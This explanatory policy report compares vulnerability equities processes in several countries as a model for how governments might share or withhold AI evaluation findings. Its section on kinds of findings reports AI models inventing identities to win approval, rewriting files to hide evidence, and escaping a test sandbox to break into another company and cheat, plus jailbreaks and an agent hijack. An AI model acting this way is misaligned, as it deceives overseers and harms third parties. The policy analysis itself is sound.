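# Vulnerability equities processes as a precedent for states withholding AI evaluation findings

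## What might a government learn from testing an AI model, and from whom might it keep the result?

Since 2023 several governments have set up public bodies to test advanced AI models, often before their release. These AI institutes examine what a model could help an attacker do, how easily a user can get around its protections, and how it behaves when left to work alone. Some findings matter for security, and the government has to decide whom to tell. Governments have long faced a similar choice over flaws in ordinary software, which they can report for repair or keep for espionage. The United States has a formal procedure for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP).

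Suppose that an institute tests an unreleased model and finds that it can break into a widely used web browser. Similar things have happened. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic claimed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had discovered thousands of unknown software flaws, some decades old, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The model reportedly helped identify 271 flaws in the Firefox browser alone (Wired-Gov, *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, 2026).

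The institute's government could tell the browser's maker, which would fix the flaw. It could tell the model's developer, which might delay the release or strengthen the safeguards. It could warn allied governments, whose ministries use the same browser. Or it could wait a month while it protects its own networks, or say nothing because its intelligence service would like to use the flaw. An ally that isn't warned has no easy way to learn that the government withheld a finding.

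### How software flaws normally get fixed

A security flaw lets someone make a program do what its maker never intended, such as give them control of the device it runs on. The maker, or vendor, fixes the flaw by issuing a patch, which is corrected code that users must install. A zero-day is a flaw that the vendor does not know about, so no patch exists. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw.

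Most researchers who find a zero-day follow some form of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they tell the vendor privately, give it time to prepare a patch, and then publish. Google's research team Project Zero allows 90 days, or less if the patch comes sooner. Some fixes take longer. The public learned of Meltdown, a flaw in Intel processors, about seven months after Intel did.

The ordinary, well-regarded way of handling a software flaw includes a period of secrecy. But a government that retains a flaw does not tell the vendor, so the flaw remains in every copy of the program, including its allies' copies.

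### Who tests the models, and how

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the oldest of the institutes, opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It described four techniques in an early statement of its methods (AI Safety Institute, 2024). Automated question sets test a model's abilities broadly but not deeply. In red-teaming, experts probe the model by hand and try to break its safeguards. Human uplift studies compare what people achieve with the model to what they achieve with existing tools such as web search. In agent evaluations, the model attempts long tasks by itself, using a browser and other software.

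Testers often see more than any customer will. In 2025 AISI examined the protections against biological misuse in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), AISI received model variants without some of their guardrails, prototypes of unreleased safeguards, and the written reasoning of the system that monitors users for misuse. Companies grant this access voluntarily, and AISI has no legal power to demand it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) centres its argument on this weakness.

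The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. By October 2026 it had been renamed CAISSI. Its remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to lead unclassified evaluations and to coordinate with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on methods and tests. ExecutiveGov reported that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by the spring of 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Its agreements with developers also allow testing in classified settings.

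An American executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence service, sets the threshold for special treatment. Under the order, officials are to share these assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate" (Federal Register, 2026), a clause that doesn't mention foreign governments. Even the developers may not learn how the NSA rated their model, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

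### Five kinds of finding

An evaluation finding is anything relevant to security that a tester learns from testing an AI model. It can be a software flaw that the model discovered, a way to bypass the model's safeguards, a dangerous capability, an unwanted behaviour, or the test itself.

Software flaws sometimes turn up when nobody is looking for them. Irregular, a private firm that evaluates models for security, was making its test environments more realistic when the tests began to find real bugs. Three were zero-days, in Soft Serve, a server for storing code, and QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript. According to Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs*, all three now have patches. They were ordinary zero-days, which the makers of the two programs could repair but the developer of the model could not.

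A safeguard bypass, or jailbreak, makes a model do what its protections exist to prevent. In the 2025 exercise, the AI Security Institute (AISI) sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some describing universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests instead of just one. OpenAI changed its product in some cases, corrected its policy enforcement in others, and in others retrained the classifiers that watch for misuse. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested, but the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed fortyfold for certain kinds of malicious request.

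Some findings are part ordinary flaw and part bypass. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and at first judged them useless to an attacker. Its team then combined them with an agent hijack, in which hostile text that the agent reads gives it new instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and pose as the user on other websites.

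A model can have a dangerous capability without any fault, since it may be doing exactly what its user asked. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, applies the term to a skill that materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. In April 2026 AISI published a result of this kind for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 71.4% on expert-level cyber tasks, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). Such a score needs interpreting, because the danger depends on who is using the model and what else they have. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people could complete the multi-stage laboratory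 work. A government that had only the first study's result would give its allies a more alarming briefing than one that had both.

Unwanted behaviour is anything a model does that neither its developer nor its user intended. According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI*, AISI researchers in one 2026 test saw Anthropic's Mythos try to install malicious software, invent identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrite files to hide the evidence, all without specific instructions to do so. They stopped the exercise after about an hour. Readers of such results need to know the test conditions. In a post about an incident in its cyber testing, quoted by CyberScoop, AISI said it had deliberately permitted internet access and switched off the developer's cyber classifiers, and conceded that these choices had "to some degree"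 enabled what happened.

A single incident can produce several of these findings. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal cyber evaluations had used a previously unknown flaw to get out of their test environment and had then broken into another company, Hugging Face, to get information that would help them cheat on the test. The incident revealed a zero-day, a dangerous capability and an unwanted behaviour, and a government that learned of all three might well treat them differently.

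The least obvious thing a government might withhold is the test itself. The AI Security Institute (AISI) once tracked the progress of language models with a set of 101 microbiology questions, and a set like this loses its value if developers train on the answers. The institute has kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent such manipulation. Testers must also work out how to elicit a model's most harmful behaviour, and Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that a leaked method could help a malicious user do the same. The institute does share some of its other tools. It has published Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and in June 2026 it announced that it was releasing more of its research tools.

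### Vendor, public and partner state

In software security, disclosing a finding means telling the vendor or the public about it, normally so that someone fixes the problem. Sharing it means telling another government, openly or in confidence, and a state can do one without the other.

The vendor usually hears first because it can make the repair. CAISI immediately reported the flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent to OpenAI, which fixed them within one business day. An AI finding can involve more than one vendor, however. If a model finds a security flaw in a browser, the browser's maker can fix it, but only the model's developer can limit what the model does for its next user.

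The public learned of the ChatGPT Agent flaws later, in September 2025, from OpenAI's own account. Publication helps people protect themselves and judge a product, but it is selective. AISI said in 2024 that it aimed to publish only some of its results and would withhold proprietary, sensitive or national-security material.

A partner state, one with an alliance or a testing agreement with the holder, falls somewhere between the two. It cannot patch the browser or retrain the model, but it can protect its own networks, change what its ministries buy, and run its own tests to check the result. If it has to wait for publication, it learns only what the public learns. Sometimes, though, a partner takes part in the work from the start. CAISI carried out its 2025 research on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems together with AISI, according to NIST (2025).

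Some recipients of a finding are inside the government that made it. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that AISI's results feed into its dealings with AI companies, international counterparts and "national security partners". It names the National Cyber Security Centre among the bodies that work closely with the institute. The centre defends British networks and is part of GCHQ, which intercepts foreign communications. A finding can therefore reach people with an interest in using it before any foreign government hears of it.

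### Secrecy, delay and denied access

People use "withholding" for three acts that differ in practice. The simplest is retaining a finding, where the government keeps it for its own use and does not intend to disclose it.

Coordinated disclosure relies on telling others later, and a partner may accept a delay of some weeks if it knows the rule. A document's sensitivity can also change over time. Thurnherr divides the information held by the British and American institutes into material to share by default, material to decide case by case, and material to keep from the wider network of institutes, though perhaps not from a trusted ally. She puts the results of pre-deployment tests in the most restricted group before the model's release and moves them to the case-by-case group afterwards.

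A government can also deny a partner access to the model, so that the partner cannot make the finding itself. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes a request that the White House reportedly made to the two companies in September 2026, to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A government making such a request may not yet know what the model can do, and it needs the company, which controls the model, to comply. A partner also notices when a model fails to arrive, whereas a withheld finding may leave no trace. Denied access is therefore much easier to document, and a record made up mostly of access disputes is little evidence of how often governments keep findings to themselves.

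### Reasons for silence

From outside, one silence looks much like another. A government that wants to exploit a finding can point, truthfully, to the risk of leaks.

A government might withhold a finding for strategic advantage, a motive familiar from the history of software flaws. The finding is worth more to the government while others lack it, because its services can use the flaw or jailbreak against a target, or because its companies keep a lead over foreign rivals. A related motive is to protect itself first. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that a senior American official gave this reason for the September request, saying the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. That aim is defensive, but partners still go without the models in the meantime.

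Commercial confidentiality is a reason to withhold findings that is unrelated to espionage. An institute that has seen a company's unreleased safeguards holds trade secrets, and the company may stop cooperating if the institute shares them. Thurnherr treats this as one of the main risks of sharing, and it is most serious for an institute that cannot compel companies to give it access.

An institute that fears misuse may withhold a result even from governments it trusts, because each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. A detailed result might show a hostile group which line of work is promising, even if no method leaked with it.

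A government might also withhold a finding for political reasons. CAISI's remit includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". It could well hesitate to give a foreign regulator evidence of a fault in an American model, regardless of how useful that evidence would be to an attacker.

Institutes sometimes fail to share findings without intending to withhold them. Small institutes may lack the staff time to work out what a partner would want to know and write it up. Testers also misjudge what they have found. CAISI's team might have thought the ChatGPT Agent flaws not worth reporting to the UK if it had stopped at its first assessment.

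## How do the United States and other governments decide whether to disclose a software flaw?

The United States has had a written procedure for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw since 2010, and a public one since 2017. Ten departments and agencies take part, under a charter that favours telling the vendor and sets deadlines for most steps. Agencies mostly didn't follow the procedure in its first few years, and because their decisions are secret, outsiders can't easily judge how well they follow it now.

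### How a secret policy became a public charter

American agencies have exploited software flaws since at least the 1990s, according to the security site OODA Loop. Departments such as Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security usually want a flaw fixed, while the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are more likely to want to use it. For a long time they had no common procedure for deciding between the two. The NSA, which breaks into foreign networks and protects American ones, created its own review process in the early 2000s.

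A presidential directive on cybersecurity in January 2008 started work on an interagency policy. Officials drafted it over the next two years, and the government adopted it as a classified document in February 2010, but very little happened afterward. In Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told the journalist Kim Zetter that the NSA kept reviewing the flaws it discovered by its own rules. It did not bring them to the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, he said.

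The public learned of the process in April 2014, after researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. The flaw had been in the code since 2012. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known of it for at least two years and had exploited it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, denied that the government had known of the flaw. To make the denial credible, it revealed that the government had a formal process, "biased toward responsibly disclosing such vulnerabilities".

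Later that month Daniel (2014), in *Heartbleed*, gave the first official account of how the government makes this choice. He listed nine things he wanted to know when an agency proposed to withhold a flaw. They included how widely the vulnerable system was used, how much harm an adversary could do with the flaw, how likely someone else was to find it, how badly the government needed the intelligence, and whether it could get that intelligence some other way. The existing policy had been neglected for four years, and Daniel wrote that officials had "re-invigorated" it that spring.

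The policy itself was still secret. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, sued to obtain it in 2014 under the Freedom of Information Act. The government claimed for months that the whole document was classified, then released a censored copy shortly before a court hearing. EFF complained that the censors had removed every reference to offensive use, including a phrase that the White House had already published. The government released a fuller version in January 2016.

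Pressure grew after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools stolen from the NSA. On 15 November 2017 the White House published a new charter, along with a statement reproduced in *Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (Sauter, 2017). The 2010 document had put the government's interests first. Under the new charter, agencies are to give priority to the public's interest in cybersecurity and disclose a flaw unless they can show a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

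### One flaw, step by step

Suppose NSA analysts find a flaw in the software of a router that small offices use in many countries. The charter covers newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known, so this one qualifies. The analysts must submit it to the executive secretariat as soon as practicable, but the charter doesn't specify a number of days. Their submission describes the flaw, names the affected products and recommends either disclosing the flaw or retaining it, which the charter calls "restricting".

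The NSA also runs the secretariat and keeps the records of the whole process, so in this example one part of the agency files its paperwork with another.

The secretariat has one business day to notify the other members and ask which of them have an equity, or interest at stake, in the router. The members are:

- the Departments of State, the Treasury, Justice (with the FBI), Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce, and Defense (with the NSA and Cyber Command);
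- the Central Intelligence Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence;
- the Office of Management and Budget, which supervises federal spending and administration.

Any member that claims an equity has five business days to say whether it agrees with the NSA's recommendation. If the NSA wants to keep the flaw secret and the Commerce Department objects because American firms own the router, the two sides and the secretariat have up to seven business days to discuss it. If they can't agree, they put the options to the Equities Review Board, on which all the members sit. The board meets monthly, or sooner in an emergency. According to Zetter, the agency that found the flaw can bring in experts to argue its side.

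The board tries to reach a consensus, and votes if it cannot. The result is preliminary. An agency with an equity can contest it by notifying the secretariat, which sends the dispute to the more senior committees of the National Security Council. If no agency contests the result, it becomes final.

If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the NSA should tell the router's maker within seven business days when possible. The agency that found the flaw normally does this because it knows the flaw best, though it may ask another agency to do it. The NSA is also supposed to follow up. If the maker ignores the warning or moves too slowly for the risk, the NSA informs the secretariat, and the government can look for other ways to limit the danger.

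If the board decides to retain the flaw, it must review that decision every year until the flaw is disclosed, becomes public or is fixed. If evidence emerges that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting the flaw, whoever learns of it must notify the secretariat, and the members then have one business day to decide whether to disclose the flaw.

Disclosing a disputed flaw to the vendor can take about two months, even without an appeal. The deadlines allow 13 business days for correspondence, up to a month of waiting for the board, and seven business days to notify the vendor. The vendor begins work on a patch only after that.

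### What the agencies weigh

An annex to the charter sets out four groups of considerations, of which the defensive ones are the most detailed. Agencies consider where and how widely people use the product, how severe the flaw is, what access an attacker would need, and how likely others are to find it. They also consider whether disclosure would do more harm than good. Attackers can find the flaw by comparing the patched code with the old code, which leaves anyone who hasn't installed the patch worse off. So the agencies must judge whether enough federal systems, American businesses and consumers would install the patch to outweigh this harm.

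A second group of questions covers intelligence, law enforcement and military operations: what the government could do with the flaw, against which targets, whether it has another way of doing the same thing, and whether disclosure would reveal an intelligence source or method.

The commercial and international groups are much shorter. In these, agencies consider the risk to the government's relations with industry and with other countries if its knowledge of the flaw came out.

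The international criterion covers only what happens if other countries learn that Washington knew about the flaw. No criterion requires agencies to count the damage that the flaw itself could do to an ally's hospitals or ministries. They may count it anyway, because the question about where people use a product has no national limit, but the question about who would install a patch mentions only American users. Daniel's 2014 list asked about "core internet infrastructure", other critical infrastructure, the American economy and national security systems, and none of its nine questions mentioned allies. The State Department can speak for allies on the board if it chooses to.

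### Telling some people but not the vendor

The charter also allows several options that fall between full disclosure and silence. The government can advise certain organisations on how to protect themselves without describing the flaw. It can limit how its own agencies use the flaw. It can reach the vendor by "indirect means", a phrase that Zero Day found the process's rules do not explain. Or it can inform other parts of the American government, and allied governments, "at a classified level".

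That last option is the closest the charter comes to a rule on partner states. In the router case, the NSA could keep the flaw from the manufacturer and still warn its British counterpart, GCHQ, which could then have the routers in British ministries replaced or closely watched. The warning would do much less for a dentist in Leeds who owns the same router. GCHQ could not tell the manufacturer or the public without revealing the secret, and an intelligence service normally needs consent from the service that shared a secret before passing it on. GCHQ could also use the flaw for its own espionage, which would give both services an interest in keeping it unfixed.

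The charter contains a presumption in favour of telling vendors about a flaw, but none in favour of telling allies. When the government discloses a flaw, allies benefit too, because the patch is available to everybody. When it retains one, an ally's safety depends on the board choosing to inform it, which the board is not required to do. The government has never published how often the board informs allies.

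### Flaws that bypass the decision

Some flaws never reach the board, and others reach it with the decision already constrained. Government researchers don't have to submit a bug they intend to report quickly. Badly configured systems and devices built without any security features are also exempt, since they have no hidden mistake to disclose.

The most important exceptions come from agreements with outsiders. Agencies buy some flaws from private sellers. A seller who wants to sell a flaw to other customers too will insist on a non-disclosure agreement, because a patch would make the flaw worthless. Flaws can also come from foreign governments, under a memorandum of understanding that limits what the recipient may do. The 2017 charter says such agreements may limit the government's options, while Zetter calls the flaws they cover exempt from review. She says agencies must still report excluded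 flaws to the board's chair and tell the other members how many they have excluded, so the exclusions are at least visible inside the government.

Flaws that foreign partners share with the United States are not always exempt from the board's review. Whether a flaw goes through the full procedure seems to depend on the terms under which it was shared. A partner can therefore stop the United States from warning a vendor, even an American one. However, a partner that expected Washington to disclose whatever it received might share less.

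### What the published numbers show

The best-known figure comes from the NSA's *Discovering IT Problems, Developing Solutions, Sharing Expertise* (October 2015), which stated that the agency had historically released more than 91% of the vulnerabilities that had gone through its internal review and were in products "made or used in the United States". Vendors had fixed some of the remainder before the NSA notified them, and the agency had kept the others secret for national security reasons.

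People often cite the 91 percent figure as the VEP's disclosure rate, but it describes the NSA's own review. Nextgov's *NSA chief says agency discloses '91 percent' of zero day bugs* (2015) explained that the procedure had once been internal to the NSA and had since come under the National Security Council. The word "historically" covers an unspecified number of years, many of them presumably before the interagency process was functioning.

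EFF pointed out that the figure excludes flaws that never entered the review. Its other objection to the wording is weaker. It quoted the NSA as counting products "made and used" in the United States, and asked what that meant for open-source programs with contributors abroad. The NSA's own page has "or" instead of "and", so a program written entirely in Germany counts if Americans use it. But the figure still excludes software that is neither made nor used in the United States, some of which may matter a lot to an ally.

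The NSA often uses a flaw in its own attacks before telling the vendor, according to current and former officials cited by The Japan Times (2015). A flaw that the agency exploited for two years and then reported would count towards the 91%. One of the nine questions that Daniel had published the year before was whether the government could use a flaw for a short time before disclosing it, so the practice was not exactly a secret, but few readers of the percentage would have guessed it. Denelle Dixon-Thayer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, called it "a really important question" whether disclosure came only after an attack, according to Lincoln Daily News.

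A percentage also counts every flaw equally. Chaouki Bekrar, whose company Zerodium paid researchers for zero-days, told Nextgov that some vulnerabilities are more critical than others. The NSA's 91 percent figure would still be accurate if the agency reported 91 minor bugs and withheld nine that gave access to most of the world's phones.

The second set of numbers comes from a reporting requirement that Congress passed in 2019. Each year, the Director of National Intelligence must send the intelligence committees a classified report on how many flaws agencies submitted to the process, how many they excluded and how many they disclosed. An unclassified appendix must give the number disclosed and the number that vendors then patched. The requirement reaches back to 2018. When Zetter wrote about it, soon after the Biden administration left office, only one appendix was public, for fiscal year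 2023, which Senator Ron Wyden had posted.

The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, a very short document from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, reports that the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities to vendors or the public. Of these, 29 were new submissions and ten were flaws from earlier years that the board had reconsidered.

The 39 disclosures aren't enough to confirm or refute the older percentage, because the number of flaws retained is missing. Disclosing 29 new flaws that year would match the 91% rate if agencies had submitted 32, but the rate would be 10% if they had submitted 290. The count includes only flaws disclosed to vendors or the public, so it leaves out any that the government shared only with allies in confidence.

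The ten reconsidered flaws are more informative. They show that the government sometimes discloses a flaw it had decided to keep, which is the purpose of the yearly review. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive who has advised the government, reasoned in Zero Day that each time the board had reviewed those flaws before, it must have found that the risk had not risen enough to stop using them. Nobody has said what changed in 2023. Other hackers may have found the same flaws, and knowing that would help outsiders judge how long a retained flaw stays secret. The ten may equally have lost their value to the agencies.

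The most awkward entry is the number of disclosed flaws that vendors patched, which the office lists as unknown because the intelligence community does not collect it. Under the charter, the agency that notifies a vendor is supposed to follow up so that the board can judge whether the vendor's response was good enough. Agencies may follow up case by case without anyone adding up the results, or they may not follow up. Either way, the government can't show Congress that its disclosures led to repairs, which are the purpose of disclosure.

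### The main criticisms, and how officials answer them

Some critics object to retaining flaws at all. In the Heartbleed post, Daniel conceded that a "huge stockpile" of undisclosed flaws would leave Americans exposed and would not serve national security. But he argued that if the government gave up the practice entirely, it would lose intelligence that might stop a terrorist attack or the theft of American inventions. It might also lose a chance to improve its defences, since an agency that exploits one flaw to get into an adversary's systems may discover worse flaws that the adversary is using. Rob Joyce, who held the same White House job when the 2017 charter came out, also defended keeping a limited set of capabilities, as MDL (2017) reported in *The New Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process Charter*. These arguments are reasonable, but they rest on successes that officials can't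 describe in public, so outsiders have to take the benefits largely on trust.

Others accept that governments will keep some flaws secret but worry about who decides. When the older charter became public, civil-liberties groups objected that only government agencies took part, that nobody represented the public, and that no independent body supervised the members. The 2017 revision put the National Security Council in charge but gave no seat to anyone outside government. There is some evidence that the members do consider defense. In a 2015 Lincoln Daily News article, a former official said that Homeland Security was often the most vigorous "dove", pressing for disclosure before someone else found the same flaw. A serving official said in the same article that the share of serious flaws disclosed had not jumped after the National Security Council took over. That could mean the NSA had already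 been disclosing nearly everything, as it claimed, or that bringing in the other agencies made little difference.

Wyden's office wants to know how the agencies vote, and an aide told Zero Day that the public can't see how many decisions are unanimous, how often the offensive agencies outvote the defensive ones, or how many cases are appealed. Publishing these figures wouldn't reveal any particular flaw, so the usual objection to openness is weaker here. Daniel warned in 2014 that exposing too much could make it impossible to collect intelligence, but he also wrote that citizens lose trust in a government that isn't transparent enough.

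Moussouris raises a more basic doubt about whether anyone can do the weighing properly. She used to work on security strategy at Microsoft, and says even Microsoft struggles to judge how dangerous a flaw in its own products is. It may know how many customers bought a program directly, but it is much less likely to know which resellers have built the same code into medical devices, bank machines or power stations. If the maker can't measure the exposure, an interagency board with five days to respond will be guessing too. This also matters for allies, because many of the indirect users, who are the hardest to count, are abroad.

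Congress has written only the process's reporting duties into law. The rest is policy, which a president can change as long as the intelligence committees are told. Jason Healey, a scholar at Columbia University and a former government cyber strategist, told Zetter that he could easily imagine the default reversing, so that agencies kept a flaw unless they had a reason to disclose it. Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the process should change because of the number of flaws AI will uncover.

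### Britain's Equities Process

In November 2018, GCHQ and its defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published the British procedure for the first time (GCHQ and NCSC 2018). The NCSC dominates the process. According to Tech Monitor, officials can keep a flaw secret only if they find "a clear and overriding national security benefit" in doing so. This test is similar to the American one, but different people apply it.

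A flaw goes first to the Equities Technical Panel, whose experts come from GCHQ, the NCSC, the other intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence. If they can't agree, the flaw goes to the GCHQ Equity Board, which includes other departments "as required" and usually has a chair from the NCSC. The next level is the Equities Oversight Committee, under the NCSC's chief executive, whom SecurityWeek describes as the final arbiter. In exceptional cases, the chief executive can pass the decision to the director of GCHQ and then the Foreign Secretary. Officials review every decision within twelve months, or sooner if new evidence appears.

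Britain thus gives the last word, in most cases, to the head of a defensive organisation. This looks like a stronger safeguard than the American vote, which the defensive departments can lose, though the NCSC is part of GCHQ and its chief executive at the time was also a GCHQ director. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of technology companies, raised this sort of concern in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*. It welcomed the publication but noted that the decision-makers seemed to come almost exclusively from the intelligence community, and it asked for seats for industry and non-governmental groups.

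Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* that separating the NCSC from GCHQ would make things worse. The intelligence agencies would keep looking for flaws, he said, but an independent NCSC would be much less likely to hear about them or influence what happened next. He thought it naive to say the government should disclose every flaw.

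In ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*, Levy said that the default was to disclose a flaw unless there was an overriding intelligence case for withholding it or disclosure would make the product's users less safe. The WannaCry attack of 2017 spread through a Windows flaw that the NSA had kept secret. Levy told Bailiwick Express that the British process would "almost certainly" have disclosed a flaw like it, because an attack using it could spread from machine to machine by itself. He said this after the attack, when the flaw's potential for harm was already known.

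Britain, unlike the United States, has an outside official who can review the decisions. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner is a senior judge who oversees surveillance by the intelligence agencies. The commissioner first began overseeing the Equities Process at the invitation of GCHQ's director, and regulations made the role statutory on 8 December 2022, according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*. For IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*, the commissioner's staff attended a meeting of the Equity Board. They saw evidence of careful decisions about individual flaws, but doubted whether GCHQ was assessing the combined risk of those decisions over time. They also asked GCHQ to consider how to improve ministerial oversight.

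Their doubt about combined risk applies to the American system too. Each process considers flaws one at a time and reviews each retained flaw about once a year, so a government could make fifty defensible decisions to keep a flaw secret and end up with a stockpile that nobody would have approved as a whole.

### When partners have already decided

The British process exempts flaws that an ally has already put through a similar review and then shared with GCHQ. SecurityWeek noted that the American and British procedures each make an exception for flaws shared by the other country, although the American exception depends on an agreement that restricts what the government may do.

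This is efficient and protects the service that supplied the secret, but it leaves a gap. Suppose the NSA decides to keep the router flaw secret and then tells GCHQ. The American agencies have weighed the danger mainly to Americans, and the British panel never meets to weigh the danger to British users. British officials can still protect government systems and argue with the NSA in private, but Britain has no formal step for deciding whether its own public should go on using the router. IPCO writes that vulnerabilities can harm British systems "and those of our allies". It is a little odd, then, that neither country's published procedure provides for a joint decision about a flaw that exposes both.

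### Canada and Australia

Canada also keeps the decision inside its signals-intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE). Under CSE's published framework, an Equities Review Board tries to reach a consensus. If it fails, the case goes to the heads of the agency's two sides: the head of the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which defends networks, and the deputy chief for signals intelligence, who collects foreign communications. If they can't agree either, the chief of CSE, who is responsible for both sides, decides. This puts defence and espionage on a more equal footing than the British arrangement does. Two outside bodies, one of them a committee of parliamentarians, can review the results.

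The Australian Signals Directorate published its principles for disclosing software flaws in 2019. Its default is to disclose the weaknesses it finds, but it may keep one secret if it offers a novel opportunity to collect foreign intelligence. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, an independent watchdog, can examine the directorate's activities.

The British, Canadian and Australian systems resemble each other more than they resemble the VEP. The American departments responsible for trade, energy and foreign affairs have permanent seats in the VEP. In the other three countries, a single agency or officials close to it make the decision, and an outside judge or inspector can read the files. An ally checking whether a flaw was treated fairly would have more advocates in the American process but better inspectors in the other three. None of the four countries gives foreign governments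 a right to be told how a flaw was handled.

### China's reporting rule

Chinese regulations that took effect on 1 September 2021 require companies to tell the government about flaws in their own products, whereas the four allied procedures apply to flaws that a government has found, bought or received. A company that provides network products in China must report a flaw in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. The state encourages independent researchers to report flaws to the ministry too, but the regulations don't require them to.

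Two days is too short to write and distribute most patches, so the ministry will often know about a flaw while every copy of the product is still open to attack. Unlike the American and British processes, the regulations contain no published test for deciding whether the state may use the flaw in the meantime. A foreign company that sells in China faces the same deadline, so it might have to describe a flaw to Beijing before its own government or its customers elsewhere know about it.

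The regulations also restrict who can learn of the flaw. Nobody may publish it before a fix is available unless the vendor and the authorities agree, or share details of an undisclosed flaw with any foreign organisation or individual except the product's maker. A researcher in Shanghai who finds a flaw in an American browser can tell the browser's American maker, but not a German security agency, even if German ministries use the browser.

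## When does a government gain by keeping a flaw secret, and what has that cost its allies?

A government that keeps a software flaw secret can use it to break into its targets' computers, but its own computers remain exposed to the same flaw. Codebreakers in the early Cold War rarely faced this problem. In *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2016), Jason Healey explained that the Soviet Union used its own communications technology, so the Americans could break it without putting any American company at risk. The internet then put nearly everyone on similar or identical products, so a flaw that lets the NSA into a Russian ministry today probably lets somebody into a Danish shipping company too.

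### The case for keeping a flaw

A government can gain by keeping a flaw secret when a target is hard to reach any other way. In RAND's 2017 study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart point out that attackers use zero-days against organisations that install patches diligently. Against a careless target, an older flaw that already has a patch is enough. The people an intelligence service most wants to watch, such as a rival service or the staff of a weapons programme, are more likely to be careful. If the service reports the only flaw that gets it into their network, it may wait years for another.

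The NSA also relies on an idea it calls NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", which covers flaws so hard to exploit that the agency believes only the United States can do it. In 2013 Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of an encryption weakness that takes "four acres of Cray computers in the basement" to use. He saw no legal or ethical duty to have such a flaw patched, since leaving it open gave nobody else an advantage.

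A related argument is that when the NSA reports flaws it holds, a rival service loses the use of them only if it holds them too. If the rival's collection of flaws is entirely different, the NSA gives up intelligence and the rival loses nothing.

Healey estimated that the government kept very few new zero-days each year, "probably only single digits". From interviews, public documents and budget figures, he put the NSA's total stock in the dozens. He had expected hundreds and had only "moderate confidence" in the result, according to Fortune (2016). If he was right, officials were being selective, though even a small stock is dangerous if it includes a flaw in Windows.

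### The case against

The NOBUS argument depends on the agency protecting both its knowledge and its tools. Once NSA engineers have turned a difficult flaw into a finished exploit, a thief may need little of their skill to use it. In August 2016 the Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's tools, which exposed flaws in security products from companies including Juniper and Fortinet. Healey noted that American companies and infrastructure relied on these products for protection, as did systems in the rest of the world. Some of the tools were reportedly simple enough for almost anyone to use. Hayden, who had defended the NSA through earlier scandals, said he could not defend an agency that held powerful tools and failed to keep control of them.

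An agency can also reveal an exploit by using it. In 2019 the security firm Symantec reported that a hacking group linked to China had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016, months before the first leak. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them after observing an American attack.

Flaws that agencies buy are even harder to defend as NOBUS, because anyone with enough money could have bought them.

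Someone else may also find the flaw independently, which is called rediscovery. Better security at the NSA can reduce theft, but it can't stop others from examining the same code. If rediscovery is rare, a careful government can keep a flaw secret for years at little risk. If it's common, the government leaves its own citizens exposed for an advantage that won't last.

### Two attempts to measure rediscovery

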